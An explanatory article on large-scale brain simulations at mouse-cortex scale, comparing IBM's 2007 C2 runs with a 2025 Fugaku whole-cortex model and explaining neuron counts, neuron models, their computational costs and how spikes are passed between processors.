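# Simulating a brain at the scale of a mouse cortex: what the early runs achieved and what they cost

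## The mouse cortex and what it means to simulate it

A large-scale brain simulation is a computer program that models the electrical activity of many nerve cells over time, along with the connections through which they affect one another. Neuroscientists use such programs to study how activity spreads and settles in big networks, and some hope that the same methods will one day reproduce a whole brain. The mouse is an obvious animal to start with, since its brain is small for a mammal's and biologists have studied it more than any other. *Scaling, Stability, and Synchronization in Mouse-sized (and Larger) Cortical Simulations* (Ananthanarayanan and Modha, 2007), a February 2007 paper from IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, described a network with about as many cells and connections as a mouse's cerebral cortex. The simulation ran on a supercomputer, many times slower than real time.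 Larger and more detailed runs followed, up to a 2025 model of the whole mouse cortex. Comparing them requires some terms from biology and computing.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that handles electrical signals. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input, and a long thin fibre, the axon, carries output. Input raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that runs along the axon to other neurons. The axon meets each of them at a synapse, a junction where an arriving spike releases a chemical that changes the receiving cell's voltage slightly. Synapses differ in strength, meaning the size of that change.

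Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain* (Keller, Erö and Markram, 2018) puts the inhibitory share at 15 to 20 per cent of cortical neurons, which modellers usually round to a fifth. Too little inhibition easily leads to runaway firing across the network, while too much silences it.

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, in hertz (Hz). In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give a range for the mouse from below 0.001 Hz to 50 Hz or more, and note that researchers who calculate the energy budget of rodent cortex assume an average of 4 Hz.

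Synapses also change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity and regard as a main basis of learning. Modellers often use a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), under which a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron tends to fire just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. IBM's 2007 network included STDP, but the 2025 model has no plasticity.

### How big the target is

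The cortex is the outer sheet of the brain, between about 0.4 and 1 millimetre thick in a mouse. It processes sight, touch and sound, and helps to direct movement. It contains a minority of the brain's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 63 to 70 million neurons in an adult mouse brain. They place about 52 million of these in the cerebellum, a structure at the back that helps to coordinate movement, and only 8.6 million in the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex.

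Headline writers easily confuse the cortex with the whole brain. When IBM's group simulated a network the size of half a mouse's cortex, Live Science ran the headline *Computers Simulate 50 Percent of a Mouse Brain*. The network had 8 million neurons, or between 11 and 13 per cent of the number in a mouse's brain.

The number of neurons in the mouse cortex is not known precisely. Ananthanarayanan and Modha assumed roughly 16 million, with 8,000 synapses each, citing Braitenberg and Schüz's *Cortex*, a standard book of anatomical measurements. According to *Number of neurons and synapses in a cubic millimeter of cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, the book gives about 90,000 neurons, 700 million synapses and 4 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre, which works out to a little under 8,000 synapses per neuron.

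Later counts of neurons are lower. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, broke down the cortex of four mice into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. One hemisphere, without the hippocampus and amygdala, held about 5.05 million neurons, so two hold about 10 million. An earlier count by Herculano-Houzel's group, in another strain of mouse and with the hippocampus included, was 13.7 million.

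Density does not explain the gap. If one spreads 5.05 million neurons over the 55.6 cubic millimetres that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took from a brain atlas, the result is about 91,000 per cubic millimetre, almost exactly the book's figure. At that density 16 million neurons would need some 178 cubic millimetres of tissue, while both hemispheres in the atlas have 111. Most of the disagreement, then, seems to be about how much tissue counts as cortex. The drawing of the border can shift the total again: without the piriform and entorhinal areas, which many anatomists leave out of the neocortex, the 2013 count drops from 10.1 million to 8.6 million, the same as the figure in Zanichelli and colleagues. (The agreement on average density also hides a lot of scatter. Keller and colleagues, who screened 101 papers, found published values for visual cortex from 92,400 to 214,000 neurons per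 cubic millimetre.)

In *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*, Reimann, Gevaert and colleagues (2019) generated a statistical wiring diagram for the entire mouse neocortex, with synapses placed to match measured densities. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners built the 2025 whole-cortex model (University of Electro-Communications, 2025).

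| Source | What it covers | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ananthanarayanan and Modha | Model, both hemispheres of cortex | 16 million | about 130 billion | 8,000 |
| Herculano-Houzel and colleagues | Count, cortex without hippocampus | 10.1 million | – | – |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Estimate, neocortex | 8.6 million | – | – |
| Reimann and colleagues | Model, neocortex | about 10 million | 88 billion | about 8,800 |
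| University of Electro-Communications | Model, whole cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | about 2,900 |

Estimates of the number of synapses vary much more than neuron counts, and anatomy does not settle which is right. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software detected 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, estimate at least 1.4 to 1.9 billion per cubic millimetre in the part of the cortex that handles touch, counting only excitatory synapses. They counted synapses in the hippocampus with an electron microscope, compared the result with fluorescent labels in the same region, and used the ratio to convert labels elsewhere into synapses. Direct electron-microscope counts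 in young rats gave less than 0.9 billion for the corresponding area, though species and age may explain some of the difference.

At these densities, 111 cubic millimetres of cortex would contain from about 58 billion to more than 150 billion synapses. IBM's network is within that range, but the 2025 model is well below it with 26 billion, so "whole cortex" describes its neuron count better than its synapse count.

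### What the program does

For every neuron, a simulation stores a state, a small set of numbers that describes the neuron's condition at one instant. For a point neuron, a model cell with no spatial shape, the state may be just a voltage and one or two other variables. A compartmental neuron, which the modeller divides into connected electrical segments along its branches, needs a set of variables for each segment. For every synapse, the simulation stores at least the identity of the receiving neuron, the synapse's strength, and a delay for the time a spike takes to reach that neuron.

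The program then moves time forward in small steps, often of one millisecond for point neurons. At each step it adds up the input that has reached each neuron, computes the new voltage from the old one by a fixed equation, and checks whether it has crossed the threshold. When a neuron crosses it, the program records a spike, resets that neuron's voltage, looks up its roughly 8,000 outgoing synapses, and schedules an input to each target, to arrive a few steps later according to the delay. If the model includes plasticity, the program also adjusts the strengths of the synapses involved. With one-millisecond steps, one second of model activity takes a thousand steps.

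A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and in networks of point neurons these events make up most of the computation. Sixteen million neurons that each fire once a second through 8,000 synapses produce nearly 130 billion events per model second. Updating them every millisecond requires 16 billion neuron updates over the same period. If the neurons fire at 4 Hz instead, the number of updates stays the same, but the number of events rises to about 510 billion.

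### Speed, memory and messages

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that ran the 2025 model, reached about 442 quadrillion operations per second, or 442 petaFLOPS, in the test used for the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. The hardware's theoretical peak is somewhat higher, but a brain simulation normally uses only a small part of it because much of the time goes to fetching and waiting for data.

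Memory is often a tighter limit than processing speed. If each synapse takes only eight bytes, IBM's network needs about a terabyte (a trillion bytes) for synapses alone. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the whole mouse brain in real time, with point neurons or simple five-compartment ones, requires about 0.1 petaFLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One current graphics processor can do the arithmetic, but the largest they cite holds 288 gigabytes, less than a third of the lower memory estimate.

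So programmers divide the network among many processors, each with its own memory and its own share of the neurons. Most neurons have targets on other processors, so their spikes have to travel as messages over the cables that link the processors. A processor cannot safely run far ahead of the others, because a spike it has not yet received might change what its own neurons do. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, or separate computing units. Adding nodes increases processing power and memory, but also message traffic. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that memory and the capacity of these links now limit simulations of mammal-sized models more than processing power does.

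The usual measure of the result is the slowdown, which is computing time divided by simulated time. A slowdown of 1 is real time. At a slowdown of 10, a simulated day takes ten days, so slow processes such as learning take a lot of computing time to study. The slowdown is hard to interpret without the firing rate, because more spikes require more computation. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) reported a slowdown of 10 for the one-hemisphere network at an average of 1 Hz. At 4 Hz, the rate assumed in energy budgets, the same machine would have had four times as many synaptic events to deliver.

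### Simulation and emulation

Researchers who want to reproduce a brain, rather than study networks in general, distinguish simulation from emulation. The distinction entered the field largely through *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail.

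A footnote in the roadmap makes this exact. Let a system have a state x(t), receive inputs I and produce outputs O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The function f determines how each state leads to the next, and g determines what an observer sees. A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It also emulates the first if F is the same as f once the states of one system are translated into those of the other. Two programs could therefore produce the same outputs by different rules, and only one of them might be an emulation.

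Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that small initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model stay within the range of what the original might have done, given its natural noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues make the same distinction, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. They also distinguish emulation from faithfulness, since a model can have the right kind of internal mechanisms and still predict the real brain badly. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least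 90 per cent of the target's neurons, which rules out any model of the cortex alone.

Neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any run of a model on a computer, and the titles of the 2007 and 2025 papers use it that way too. By the strict definition, IBM's network did not simulate a mouse either, because nobody matched its outputs to a mouse's. Ananthanarayanan and Modha linked its groups of neurons at random and wrote that its structure "is not intended to capture detailed anatomy of the mouse brain."

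### Four questions to ask of a run

The term "mouse-scale" describes only the number of cells and synapses in a simulation. Judging a run also requires knowing how much detail each cell carried, how fast the simulation ran, and how closely it resembled a real brain. A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others. The 2025 model has fewer neurons than IBM's network and about a fifth of the synapses, but it represents each neuron in much more biological detail, with hundreds of compartments per cell. It ran at most 32 times slower than real time, according to GeekWire. That is close to the roughly 34-fold slowdown that Ananthanarayanan and Modha measured with their neurons firing at about 5 Hz, but the 2025 model needed a vastly more powerful machine to achieve it.

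Likeness to a real brain is the hardest of the four to establish. Zanichelli and colleagues divide part of it into separate scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, plasticity, and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond). The wiring scale runs from random connections to a complete and verified map. Nobody has such a map for a mouse. The cubic millimetre of visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, just over one per cent of the cortex's total, and human proofreaders have so far checked only a small fraction of them.

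## How detailed the model neurons are, and what each level costs

IBM's 2007 simulations described each neuron with two variables. The 2025 model of the mouse cortex divides each neuron into many compartments and needs hundreds of variables per cell. Several standard models lie at or between these levels, and each step up in detail adds some biology but requires more arithmetic.

### Point neurons

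The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell's membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, alongside a resistor, through which the charge leaks away:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, t is time, V_rest is the voltage at which an undisturbed cell settles, R is the membrane's resistance and I(t) is the input current. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage decays, and modellers of cortex often set it to about 25 milliseconds. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so when V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

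Because an integrate-and-fire neuron has only one variable, it fires at a steady rate for as long as it receives a steady current, whereas many cortical cells slow down, fire in bursts, or wait before their first spike. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, listed 20 such behaviours and found that integrate-and-fire neurons reproduce hardly any of them. He wrote that "there is no excuse for using this model in simulations" unless a researcher wants to derive results on paper.

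The model that did best in his comparison was his own, from 2003. It adds a second variable:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

if v ≥ 30, then v becomes c and u becomes u + d

The voltage v is in millivolts, time is in milliseconds and I is the input. The recovery variable u represents the slower currents that pull the voltage back down. Because of the squared term, the voltage climbs faster and faster once it passes a certain point, so the equations produce the upstroke of the spike as well as its timing. The value 30 is the peak of the spike, not the threshold, which lies between −70 and −50 millivolts and shifts with the cell's recent activity.

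The values of four constants determine which kind of cell the model simulates. The constant a sets how fast u changes, b sets how strongly u follows the voltage, and c and d set the voltage and the jump in u after a spike. *Izhikevich model* (Musacchio, 2024) gives a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8 for an ordinary excitatory neuron. Changing a to 0.1 and d to 2 gives a fast-spiking inhibitory neuron. Keeping the excitatory neuron's a and b but setting c to −51 and d to 2 makes the cell restart so close to its threshold that it fires in rapid bursts.

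The excitatory cell, for example, rests at a voltage v of −70 and a u of −14, where both rates of change are zero. If the input jumps to 10 and the program advances in one-millisecond steps, v goes to −60, −52, −40, −12 and then 99. The last value is past the cut-off, so the program records a spike at five milliseconds, resets v to −65 and adds 8 to u. Because the higher u holds the voltage down, the next spike takes longer to arrive, and the cell's firing slows as a real one's would.

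### Ion channels and branches

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of the squid, describes what produces the spike. Ions cross the membrane through channels, protein pores that open and close with the voltage:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance and I the input current. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each g is the conductance of one kind of channel when fully open, and each E is the voltage at which that current changes direction. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and give the fraction of gates that are open. Three m gates and one h gate must all be open for a sodium channel to conduct, which explains the product m³h, and a potassium channel has four n gates.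 Each gate follows an equation of the same form:

dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V)m

where α_m is the rate at which closed gates open and β_m the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage.

The model now produces a spike without a special rule. A rise in voltage opens sodium gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. Then the h gates shut, the slower potassium gates open, and the voltage falls. The constants, unlike Izhikevich's a, b, c and d, are quantities that a physiologist can measure, so a modeller can reduce g_Na, for instance, to study a drug that blocks sodium channels. But the program has to compute the whole shape of the spike, and because channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, the time steps must be about that short. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that one spike took eight hours to work out on the hand-cranked calculators of the time.

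All three models give the cell a single voltage. In a real neuron, input at a distant synapse changes the voltage there first, and the change weakens and spreads out on its way to the soma, or cell body. For a branch without active channels, the cable equation describes this:

τ ∂V/∂t = λ² ∂²V/∂x² − V

V is now the difference from the resting voltage and x is the distance along the branch. The length constant λ equals √((d/4)·R_M/R_A), where d is the branch's diameter, R_M is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and R_A is the resistivity of the fluid inside the branch. A voltage held steady at one point on a long branch falls to 37 per cent of its value over a distance of λ.

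A compartmental neuron is this equation cut into pieces short enough to have one voltage each. For compartment j:

C_j dV_j/dt = −(channel currents in j) + Σ_k g_jk(V_k − V_j) + I_j

The sum runs over the neighbouring compartments k, g_jk is the conductance of the link between j and k, and I_j is the input from synapses on compartment j. The channel currents usually take the Hodgkin-Huxley form, with separate gates for every compartment. A common guideline, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, is to make compartments a twentieth to a tenth of λ, or 100 to 200 micrometres if λ is 2 millimetres. Compartments may have to be 10 micrometres or less where a dendrite branches heavily.

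Modellers can go into still more detail by simulating the individual atoms of a single ion channel. Zanichelli and colleagues rule out simulating brains this way because such simulations cover a few microseconds at most, even on specialised machines. They expect atomic simulations to help only indirectly, by supplying data for the coarser models.

### Counting the operations

Izhikevich estimated how many floating-point operations each model needs to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. He assumed the simplest numerical method, Euler's, in which the new value is the old value plus the rate of change multiplied by the time step. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes four operations and one comparison with the threshold, which Sandberg and Bostrom count as five operations. Izhikevich's own model takes 13. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 120 operations per step, partly because of the exponentials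 in its α and β functions. It needs ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds, for a total of 1,200 operations. Simpler models related to Hodgkin-Huxley take 72 to 600.

These figures are for a single cell body that receives a current, and leave out the synapses that deliver the current and the dendrites that carry it. Each extra compartment takes roughly as much computation as another cell body, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed compartmental neuron takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation than the list gives.

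Updating every neuron in a network for one model second takes N × K × c / Δt operations, where N is the number of cells, K the number of compartments per cell, c the number of operations per compartment per step, and Δt the step in seconds. The totals below are for 16 million cells, the number in IBM's mouse-scale network. The last two rows assume 300 compartments per cell, and the last also assumes a shorter step of 0.025 milliseconds, the default in NEURON, a widely used program for compartmental models.

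| Model neuron | Flops per cell per model millisecond | Flops for 16 million cells per model second | Multiple of integrate-and-fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 80 billion | 1 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 19 trillion | 240 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 300 compartments | 360,000 | 5.8 quadrillion | 72,000 |
| The same, with 0.025 ms steps | 1.44 million | 23 quadrillion | 288,000 |

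One simulation can thus need more than 100,000 times as much arithmetic as another to update the same number of neurons. Three separate choices multiply to produce this difference: how much arithmetic each piece of membrane requires, how many pieces there are, and how often the program updates them.

The choice of neuron model also affects whether the synapses or the neurons need more computation. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, IBM's network would deliver nearly 130 billion synaptic events per model second. In the first row, and to a large extent in the second, the synapses therefore need more computation than the neurons, and a modeller saves little by choosing the neuron that needs the least. In the bottom rows, the neurons need most of the computation, and they also take up far more memory than simpler ones. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has four variables, so a neuron with 300 compartments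 needs 1,200 stored numbers, while Izhikevich's neuron needs two.

In 2000, Howell and colleagues simulated 16 Purkinje cells, the large, heavily branched neurons of the cerebellum, with 4,500 compartments each, together with 244,000 much simpler granule cells. Sandberg and Bostrom report that two seconds of activity took two and a half hours on a 128-processor Cray supercomputer. The simulation therefore ran 4,500 times slower than real time, with about one sixty-fifth as many neurons as IBM's network.

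### How reliable the list is

Izhikevich's figures depend on the longest time step he judged acceptable for each model, which was one millisecond for his own. The hand calculation above, which used that step, put the first spike at five milliseconds. Very short steps put it at roughly 3.5 milliseconds. The equations and the input are the same, so the delay of about 1.5 milliseconds is numerical error.

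Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, solved three of the models with three numerical methods and found how short the time steps had to be for an accurate solution. Integrate-and-fire was still the least computationally demanding, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models were about equal. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, nearly reversed the ranking. In their tests, Hodgkin-Huxley was the most accurate and efficient model and Izhikevich's was the most computationally demanding. They concluded that operation counts are a poor guide to the computing resources a simulation needs.

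Both studies tested only regular spiking, and Skocik and Long required accuracy in solving a model's own equations, not likeness to a living cell. An error of a millisecond or two may well not matter in a randomly wired network built to study average firing rates, but it could matter under STDP, because it can reverse the order of two spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom think it prudent for an emulation to resolve time more finely than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues now give wide ranges instead of single figures: 4 to 40 flops per millisecond for integrate-and-fire, from about 10 up to thousands for Izhikevich's model, and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin-Huxley.

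Izhikevich's neuron has a 90-fold advantage in computation over a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron only when the time steps are coarse. Whichever side is right about these point neurons, a branching neuron with 300 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes about 300 times as much computation as a neuron with one.

### Do networks need the detail?

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how detailed model neurons should be. According to *How Good are Neuron Models?*, electrophysiologists, who record from cells, generally prefer models with ion channels and branches, while theoreticians prefer simple threshold models.

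Cortical neurons communicate mainly by spikes, so the theoreticians argue that if a simple rule predicts when a cell will fire, the rest of the network receives the same signals whether or not the program simulates the dendrites. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, supports this with recordings from several brain regions and species. Lynn fitted models that account for how a neuron's activity depends on each input separately and assume nothing about combinations of inputs. Such a model is equivalent to a basic artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability of firing. These models explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity. This is good evidence about activity of the kind recorded, but weaker evidence about how a cell would respond to unusual input, and the unexplained variability could matter for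 a particular computation.

The argument for modelling dendrites is that nearby synapses affect one another. Many excitatory synapses in the cortex have NMDA receptors, channels that pass much more current when the voltage around them is already high. An input therefore has more effect if neighbouring synapses on the same branch have just been active, and a model that simply sums all inputs leaves this out. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these effects might be too important to omit, and that an emulation might have to compute at least some parts of the neuron separately.

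It is hard to judge from the equations how much complexity this adds, but David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found a way to measure it in a 2021 paper, which forms part of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They took a detailed compartmental model of a rat neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, fed it random input for more than 200 hours of simulated time, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and they required at least 0.991.

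A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. The layer 5 cell required five to eight layers. The most closely analysed network had seven layers of 128 channels each and received the last 153 milliseconds of input. After the NMDA currents were removed from the cell, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Restricting the synapses to a smaller part of the dendritic tree also made the cell easier to imitate, so the depth required did not depend on NMDA receptors alone.

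The seven-layer network had about ten million adjustable parameters, which makes a single neuron look very complicated. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that much of this apparent complexity came from the type of network used. They designed a model with a structure closer to a neuron's. It adds up the inputs on each branch, combines the branch totals with a small network, and feeds the results into a set of slowly fading memory variables. With 15 of these variables and 5,329 parameters, it predicted the same cell's spikes with an AUC of 0.9915.

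That is a reduction of nearly 2,000-fold, but it does not show that a point neuron is enough. Spieler and colleagues also trained a leaky integrate-and-fire model on the same data. It reached only 0.912, ranking about ten times as many pairs of moments wrongly as their own model did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fitted integrate-and-fire model seems never to have reached its own firing threshold. A version of their own model with one memory variable and linear summation did slightly better, at 0.926. Their model also needed the small network that combines its branches, as accuracy dropped without it.

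This suggests that the imitation needs an intermediate amount of computation. If each of its 5,329 parameters is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per model millisecond, it needs about 10,000 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and at least 360,000 for the 300-compartment cell in the table. The 10,000 operations also include weighting more than a thousand inputs, which the table leaves out. A network of 16 million such cells would need roughly 170 trillion operations per model second. Other methods may save less. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a single-compartment model with a small trained network in place of the dendrites. This model closely matched the soma voltage of a detailed hippocampal cell model but ran at most ten times faster.

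Zanichelli and colleagues cite a related, older view that two to five compartments are enough for many purposes. The imitation studies don't directly contradict it. They share the weakness that the cell they imitate is itself a model, and if that model exaggerates the NMDA currents, it also exaggerates the cell's complexity. These studies show what a cell can do under random stimulation, whereas Lynn's analysis concerns what neurons in recorded circuits mostly do. Both could be right if cortical cells are capable of complicated responses that make up a small share of their everyday activity. The disagreement would then be about whether a network without those responses still learns and behaves the same way, which neither kind of study tests.

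A level of detail that suffices for a mouse brain may be too coarse for a human one. In a review of models of human neurons, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report that the dendrites of human pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, contain numerous compartments that work separately. Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and others have since turned the imitation test into a standard scale. According to *FCI neuron TCNs*, their Hugging Face page of trained networks, they trained a fixed three-layer network on each of 24 neuron models and scored each neuron by how badly the network imitated it. An AUC of 0.999 gives a complexity of 0, and 0.9 gives a complexity of 1. Their 2026 paper attributes the complexity of human cortical neurons to the shape of their dendrites and the nonlinear response of their synapses.

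Zanichelli and colleagues propose to determine by experiment how much detail is necessary, starting with small animals, where researchers can record a large part of the nervous system and compare models against it. *BrainFuse* (2026) includes a small test of this on the worm *C. elegans*. Its networks had to predict the activity of the command interneurons, which help to control movement, from the recorded activity of sensory neurons. Networks of Hodgkin-Huxley units had lower errors than networks of leaky integrate-and-fire units across a wide range of sizes. But most of the worm's neurons signal with graded voltages rather than spikes, so the integrate-and-fire units were probably at a disadvantage that they would not have in a model of mouse cortex.

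## The 2007 mouse-scale simulations: method, speed and hardware

In 1956 a team at IBM simulated 512 neurons on one of the large computers of the day, according to Modha's *FAQs and Summary* (2007). The largest network that IBM's Almaden group ran in 2007 had 55 million neurons, about 100,000 times as many. The group wrote its own simulator, which it was calling C2 by November 2007. All the runs used BlueGene/L, an IBM supercomputer that gets its speed from tens of thousands of fairly slow processors.

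Modha wanted the group's simulations to be fast as well as large, so that researchers could change a setting, see what the network did, and try again. The mouse-scale run simulated five seconds of activity in under three minutes. The same five seconds would have taken more than six hours at the 4,500-fold slowdown of the Purkinje-cell simulation from 2000. Much of C2's design is meant to avoid such delays in a network with thousands of synapses per neuron.

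### Neurons on a clock, synapses on demand

C2 updates every neuron once per millisecond of model time, whether or not the neuron has received input ("clock-driven" updating). It updates a synapse only when a neuron at either end has fired ("event-driven" updating).

Synapses are idle most of the time. If neurons fire at 1 Hz, a synapse has two events per model second, one when the sending neuron fires and one when the receiving neuron fires, which matters for STDP. Updating it every millisecond would take 1,000 updates. The event-driven method updates it only at the two events, which reduces the work for the mouse-scale network's 131 billion synapses from 131 trillion updates per model second to 262 billion. Waiting for an event loses little, because the program can calculate from the elapsed time how far an earlier spike's influence has faded.

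A neuron receives spikes much more often than a single synapse does. With 8,000 incoming synapses, each carrying one spike per second, it receives an average of eight spikes per millisecond. An event-driven program would update the neuron eight times per millisecond, while C2 updates it once, and would also have to keep the events in order. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the event-driven method therefore loses its speed advantage in highly connected networks.

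An event-driven program can still be more accurate than a clock-driven one, which usually records spikes only at fixed time steps. A clock-driven program can also miss a spike altogether if a neuron's voltage crosses the threshold and falls back between two steps, according to *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a 2007 review of simulation methods by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues. IBM's group used a time step of one millisecond, which is coarse by the standards of the field. NEST, a free simulator that many neuroscientists use, has a default step of 0.1 milliseconds.

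In outline, each processor does the following for every millisecond of model time:

1. It collects the synaptic events due in that millisecond and adds the strength of each synapse to the input of the receiving neuron. Under STDP, it also weakens a synapse if the receiving neuron fired shortly before the spike arrived.
2. It computes the new state of each of its neurons.
3. If a neuron has fired, it resets the neuron and strengthens those incoming synapses that delivered a spike shortly before.
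4. It works out which other processors hold targets of the neurons that fired, and sends each of those processors one message.
5. It reads the messages that other processors have sent, looks up the synapses that the reported spikes will reach, and schedules an event for each one.

### Delays and messages

A scheduled event takes effect between 1 and 20 milliseconds after the spike. In the mouse-scale network, Ananthanarayanan and Modha spread the delays of excitatory groups evenly over that range and gave all inhibitory groups a delay of 1 millisecond.

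The delays make it easier to divide the work among processors. Every spike takes at least one millisecond to arrive, so nothing that happens on one processor during a step can affect another until the next step. The processors can therefore compute a whole step independently and exchange spikes once, at the end. With a shorter minimum delay, they would have to communicate more often.

Brette and colleagues write that delayed events are usually stored in a circular list with one slot for each time step up to the longest delay. With 20 slots, a spike fired at millisecond 507 with a delay of 16 is due at millisecond 523. Dividing 523 by 20 leaves a remainder of 3, so the program puts the event in slot 3. When the clock reaches 523, the program processes everything in slot 3 and empties it for reuse. The program adds and removes each event only once, so handling delays takes little computation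 per event, and a shorter time step does not increase it.

Messages between processors were a bigger problem. A naive program would send one message per synaptic event, or 8,000 for every spike. C2 instead combined all the spikes that one processor had for another into a single message. The receiving processor then had to find the individual synapses, so it needed its own record of which of its neurons each sending neuron reached.

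The saving depends on the wiring, which was favourable in the mouse-scale network. Ananthanarayanan and Modha divided the neurons into 32,768 groups of 500. Each group sends axons to 100 other groups, and each of its neurons makes 80 synapses in each of those groups, or 8,000 in total. With 8,192 processors, each processor holds four groups, or 2,000 neurons. If every group sits on a single processor, a spike has to reach at most 100 processors, and one notice covers all 80 synaptic events in a target group. At 5 Hz, the 2,000 neurons on a processor produce about ten spikes per millisecond, which cause 80,000 synaptic events. Because the processor's four groups have at most 400 target groups, it can report all ten spikes in at most 400 messages.

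A processor also has to know how many messages to wait for. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (Helias, Kunkel and colleagues, 2012) explains that C2 communicated in two stages. In the first, a joint operation called a reduce-scatter, each processor contributes a list with an entry for every processor in the machine, for example a 1 if it has a message for that processor and a 0 if not. The machine adds the lists and gives each processor its own total, the number of messages to expect. In the second stage, the processors send the messages directly to one another.

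The joint operation also synchronizes the processors, since none can finish it until all have contributed. If one processor is late because its neurons fired more than usual, the other 8,191 wait for it. The operation takes place a thousand times per simulated second.

Helias and colleagues, who were adapting NEST to supercomputers, thought IBM had documented this communication scheme well but had not described in enough detail how C2 located each neuron's targets when it built the network, or how it stored them. IBM had also not released C2 or its source code. Outside researchers therefore could not rerun the simulations, and the reported speeds and sizes rest on IBM's own account.

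### The cost of a model second

Brette and colleagues give a general formula for the computation that a clock-driven program needs per second of model time:

c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p

N is the number of neurons and dt is the time step in seconds, so N/dt is the number of neuron updates per model second. The constant c_U is the computation needed for one update. In the other term, F is the average firing rate in hertz and p is the number of synapses per neuron, so N × F × p is the number of synaptic events per model second. The constant c_P is the computation needed to deliver one event.

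A more detailed neuron model raises c_U but hardly changes c_P, since delivering a spike usually means adding one number to another. Any program that delivers every spike must process at least F·N·p events, so Brette and colleagues treat that number as the minimum a good algorithm should approach.

A shortcut is part of the reason c_P can be small. When a spike arrives, it opens channels in the receiving cell, and their effect fades over some milliseconds. If the effects of all synapses of one type fade at the same rate and simply add up, the program can track their total in a single variable, rather than keeping one for each of a neuron's 8,000 synapses, and get exactly the same result. The shortcut does not work for NMDA receptors, because their current depends nonlinearly on the voltage. A model that includes them therefore needs more computation at its synapses as well as in its dendrites.

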